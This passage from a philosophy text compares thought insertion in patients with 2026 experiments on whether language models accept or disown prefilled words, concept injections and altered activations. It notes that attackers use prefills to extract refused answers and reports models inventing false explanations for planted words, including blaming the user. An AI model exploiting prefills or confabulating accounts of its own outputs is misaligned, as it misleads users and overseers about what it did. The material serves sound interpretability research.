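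Duncan's view also raises a question about immunity. Shoemaker thought that wherever people identify themselves, they could misidentify themselves. If people attribute thoughts to themselves by finding themselves in experience, as one might find a friend in a crowd, it seems that they could pick out the wrong person. One of Duncan's two answers is that nobody else ever appears in a person's experience as its subject, so there is no one to mistake for oneself. But if someone else could have appeared that way, immunity is merely de facto, like the immunity that Shoemaker allowed to memory.

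Duncan's other answer is that people may take the experience of themselves for granted, without using it to identify anyone, and question it only when it changes. This leaves logical immunity intact, but it makes healthy people much more like the bank clerk, who accepts each note until something seems wrong. It therefore weakens the case that they have a special experience of themselves at all.

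## Whether language models own or disown text placed in their context

Researchers can plant words in a large language model's side of a conversation, ask whether it meant to write them, and change its internal activity to see whether the answer changes. Large language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude. Nobody can run a comparable test on Frith's patient, because nobody can trace where he got the thought "Kill God" or alter one part of his mind to see whether he then accepts it as his own. In this section, "disowns" and "accepts" describe only what a model answers.

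### One text with marked turns

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, its context. Markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the model or the "system" (instructions from whoever runs the program). The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

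Since the model's own turns are part of this text, someone else can write them. If a user asks whether indie games are better than blockbusters, a researcher can begin the model's reply with "Blockbuster games offer", called a prefill, and the model will continue from there. Safety researchers use prefills to see how a model behaves in unusual situations, and attackers use them to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

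The text does not record who wrote each word, but the model's internal activity may contain a clue. The model processes each token through layers that produce patterns of numbers called activations, and it can draw on stored results from earlier tokens. The activations just before a word appears reflect a prediction of what will come next. A word that the model wrote will usually fit that prediction, but a planted word may not. This differs from the "mine" label that Frith imagined on each thought, because if someone planted exactly the words the model was about to write, its activations would be the same as if it had written them.

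The marker at the start of a turn can also affect whether a model claims a text as its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same message in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system's turn, so that only the marker differed. They tested 25 models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In 13 of them, the activations distinguished the message in the model's own turn from the same message in the other turns. Seven of those 13 also identified it as their own when asked who wrote it. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own turn and at most 0.07 for messages in the other turns.

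The researchers then edited the activations of six models. When they changed the internal marker on a message in the model's turn to that of a user's message, the models stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made them claim users' messages, though the effect was much weaker in some models than in others. The models had not necessarily written any of these messages, so their claims depended on the marker rather than on who wrote the text.

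Li and colleagues compare this internal mark to the signals animals use to tag their own actions, such as the one that dampens a cricket's response to its own chirps. But chirping itself produces the cricket's signal, whereas the model's mark comes from a label that anyone can attach.

### The planted word "bread"

A model's answer can also depend on what it was doing before the planted word appeared. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude correctly answered that it had not meant to say it.

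He then repeated the test using a technique called concept injection.

1. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to answer the request "Tell me about bread".
2. He subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words, which left a pattern associated with bread.
3. He added this pattern to the activations on the original sentence, before the planted word.
4. He asked again whether the model had meant to say "bread".

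This time Claude accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

Lindsey tested 50 sentences, each paired with a planted word. Injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word less often. Injecting a random other concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching concept after the planted word, while the model was reading the follow-up question. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

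Lindsey concludes that some models check their words against their earlier "intentions", by which he means stored predictions of what they were going to write. The controls do show that earlier activity matters. But the injected pattern might instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so it had not lost the words, but how it processed their meaning could still have changed.

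### Changing the stored question

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, made a similar change to Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They began some of its answers with "Haggis is", words the model had produced when asked to describe haggis. They told the model to answer and then report whether someone had written the beginning for it.

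The researchers prepared requests on eight subjects. On five of them, short prefills reliably led the model to report a prefill, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. A foreign style cannot explain these reports, because the planted words were in Llama's own style. When the model had answered freely, it correctly reported no prefill.

G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored activations for the open request with those for the request to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the model now accepted the planted opening. The probability that it would report a prefill fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. G. and Lindsey also made the same replacement after the model had freely chosen another food, and the model then disowned an answer it had written itself. They could produce this error for all eight subjects, though for some only when they made the replacement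 at the right moment.

The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored activations only when it needs to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey describe the stored activations as holding the model's intended topic, but these activations also hold the user's request. After the replacement, the model is in much the same position as if the user had asked about haggis, so it may be judging only whether the answer fits the request.

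The model also processes its own text differently without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The version of Llama not yet trained as a chat assistant showed no such difference.

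This reaction partly reflects how surprising each token is to the model, but the model's verdicts about prefills seem to depend on something else. When the researchers transferred only the part of the replacement related to surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change. Transferring the rest reproduced the whole effect.

### Internal traces or style

Some of the more capable commercial models seem to rely heavily on style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models choices such as tea or coffee and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then planted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of planted reasoning, 35% of planted openings to an answer and 9% of complete planted turns. It never disowned text it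 had written. With the prompt that worked best, it detected 95% of planted reasoning.

When another model reworded the planted text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the planted text instead imitated examples of Opus's own answers, its detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%.

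Opus's stated reasons do not settle what its verdicts were based on. In 97% of its explanations of why it thought someone had planted a piece of reasoning, Opus mentioned the format, mainly a visible tag that marked the text as reasoning. But the imitations should have had the same tag, and Opus rarely detected them. It may have made up some of these reasons after the fact, as Claude did when it explained why it had said "bread".

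A model that is sensitive to style may still be using internal traces. It would give a low probability to wording unlike its own, so it could notice a foreign style by comparing the text with its stored predictions. The haggis experiment shows that a model can detect a prefill written in its own style, at least when the content does not fit. Different models may also rely on different cues.

Models that disown text because it is out of character resemble Mary, as Stephens and Graham explain her case. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to lead ten open models into harmful answers and found something similar. On average, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of these answers. When they disowned an answer, they mostly cited their safety rules. Their responses also depended on how the question was worded, as three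 Qwen models often disowned the answers when asked whether they had meant them, but almost always denied that anyone had tampered with them.

A model can also reject the content of a planted text and still treat the text as its own. In a further test by Wang and colleagues, the planted text concerned ethics or the model's own safety. When the text was reasoning, Opus 4.5 abandoned the planted position in 87% of cases, but it almost never wrote that someone else had inserted the text. It often treated the text as its own mistake, and described one earlier answer as "overthought". The model's response is more like that of Ruth, who rejects her obsessional thought but never doubts that it is hers.

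Work on reasoning text also suggests that models look for anything odd, whoever wrote it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning texts they gave to four open models and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and was no better for their own reasoning than for another model's. They could often find an inserted irrelevant step, but hardly ever a step that had been reworded or removed. According to Napa and colleagues, earlier informal work by Cywiński and colleagues also found that models rarely noticed such changes, though they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

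Even without prefills, it is unclear how well models recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models did better than chance and one in which ten models consistently failed. In tests on programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work, whether or not it was their own.

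Opus 4.6 did much better when the researchers compared 14 models on the same set of conversations, in which they had replaced some of the assistant's turns. It rated a replacement as more suspicious than an original turn about 80% of the time, the best result of any model. The developers of these commercial models have since released stronger ones, which may give different results.

### What models do when nobody asks

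All these experiments ask the model about its text, and the question may prompt it to look for tampering. When Wang and colleagues instead asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the planted turns, and they rarely did.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with answers while 19 open models were writing them. Each model answered 100 factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever it wrote "the", a program put in another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each question had 101 replacements, making 10,100 trials per model.

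Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of the answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of answers, but stated that a word had been switched in fewer than 0.1% of all answers. Some models invented another explanation. One wrote that it had been "trying to be playful", another wrote "My mistake!", and a third blamed a typing error in the user's question.

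The tokens that followed a replacement were, on average, less predictable to all 19 models than those in a normal answer. Cetoli concludes from this that every model registers the interference internally, even if it cannot report what happened. But garbled text is hard to continue whoever wrote it, so the result does not show that the models registered the words as foreign. The test also made the switch hard to report, because the program kept replacing "the" in what the model wrote about the problem. One model wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", apparently because the program had changed the word the model was trying to name.

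The invented explanations suggest that models tend to treat text in their own turn as theirs, even when it makes no sense. People with thought insertion do the reverse when they attribute to someone else a thought that they produced themselves.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey also ran an experiment that sounds more like thought insertion. He told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one trial, it first denied detecting anything, then wrote that the word "amphitheaters" had "appeared in my mind in an unusual way".

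An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Strong injections produced apparent detection rates of up to 97%, but they pushed the model just as far towards yes when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A general tendency to say yes cannot explain why the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

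Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for this bias and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that a general bias towards yes is hard to reconcile with its findings about how models detect injections, though it warns that the setting is highly artificial. Such a bias also explains the "bread" result poorly, because the bias should have appeared when Lindsey injected a random concept.

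If Claude does detect injected concepts, it is right that they come from outside. Coliva could still say that the resulting thought, if it is one, belongs to Claude, just as she says that a thought that comes from a telepath belongs to the person who receives it. As in the experiment with the sham brain scanner, Lindsey had described an outside source in advance, so Claude did not come up with one by itself. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

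### Comparing the models with the patients

The experiments with planted text differ from thought insertion in who produced the disputed item and in whether disowning it is correct.

| Case | Who produced the item | Response | Is the response correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frith's patient and "Kill God" | The patient | Disowns it | No, on the usual view |
| Claude and "bread" | The researcher | Disowns it | Yes |
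| Claude and "bread", with a matching injection | The researcher | Accepts it | No |
| Llama and its own answer, with different stored activations | Llama | Disowns it | No |

Llama is the closest parallel to the patient, because it disowned an output it had produced. Its error shows that a system can disown an output just because its record of what led to that output was disturbed, which is roughly how Frith explained thought insertion. The error does not show that the human brain keeps such a record of its thoughts. It also does not help explain why a patient attributes a thought to a particular person, because Llama only had to report whether there had been a prefill.

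When Claude accepts "bread" as its own word, it makes a false positive error about authorship, because someone else chose the word. On Salje's preferred definition, immunity to misidentification rules out errors in this direction. But Claude is answering a question about a word already in the conversation, so its judgement is more like a memory of having said something than like introspection of a current thought. The immunity thesis therefore does not cover it.

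*Latent Introspection* (2026) also supports the comparison with memory. Researchers injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, stopped the injection, and then asked about it, so the model could detect the injection only by drawing on stored activations. With a simple question, the injection raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but with better prompts accuracy reached 84%.

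Claude's mistake about "bread" can therefore be compared to quasi-memory, as in the case of the woman with the grafted memory of a dog. Claude has a trace that makes it seem to have been about to say "bread", and somebody else chose the word. But the injected pattern does not come from the researcher's choice in the way that the woman's apparent memory comes from another person's meeting with the dog, so it is more like a false memory that happens to fit what someone else did.

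It is also unclear what "I" refers to when a model writes "I meant to say that", a problem that does not arise for Frith's patient. G. and Lindsey discuss the view that a language model simulates characters, one of which is the assistant. If "I" refers to that character, one could argue that the assistant said "bread" simply because the word appears in its turn, as Hamlet says whatever is in his lines. Claude would then be wrong about having intended the word but not about having said it. If "I" refers to the program that computes the next token, Claude is wrong about both.

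None of these experiments shows whether language models have experiences. Li and colleagues leave the question aside, and Lindsey writes that his results do not directly address whether there is anything it is like to be a model. A model without experiences lacks for-me-ness, however well it can tell its own words from planted ones. If a model did have experiences, Zahavi and Kriegel would presumably say that reading a planted word had for-me-ness as much as writing its own did, so disowning the planted word would not count against their claim. Models' descriptions of themselves are little evidence of experience, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing what goes on in their minds.
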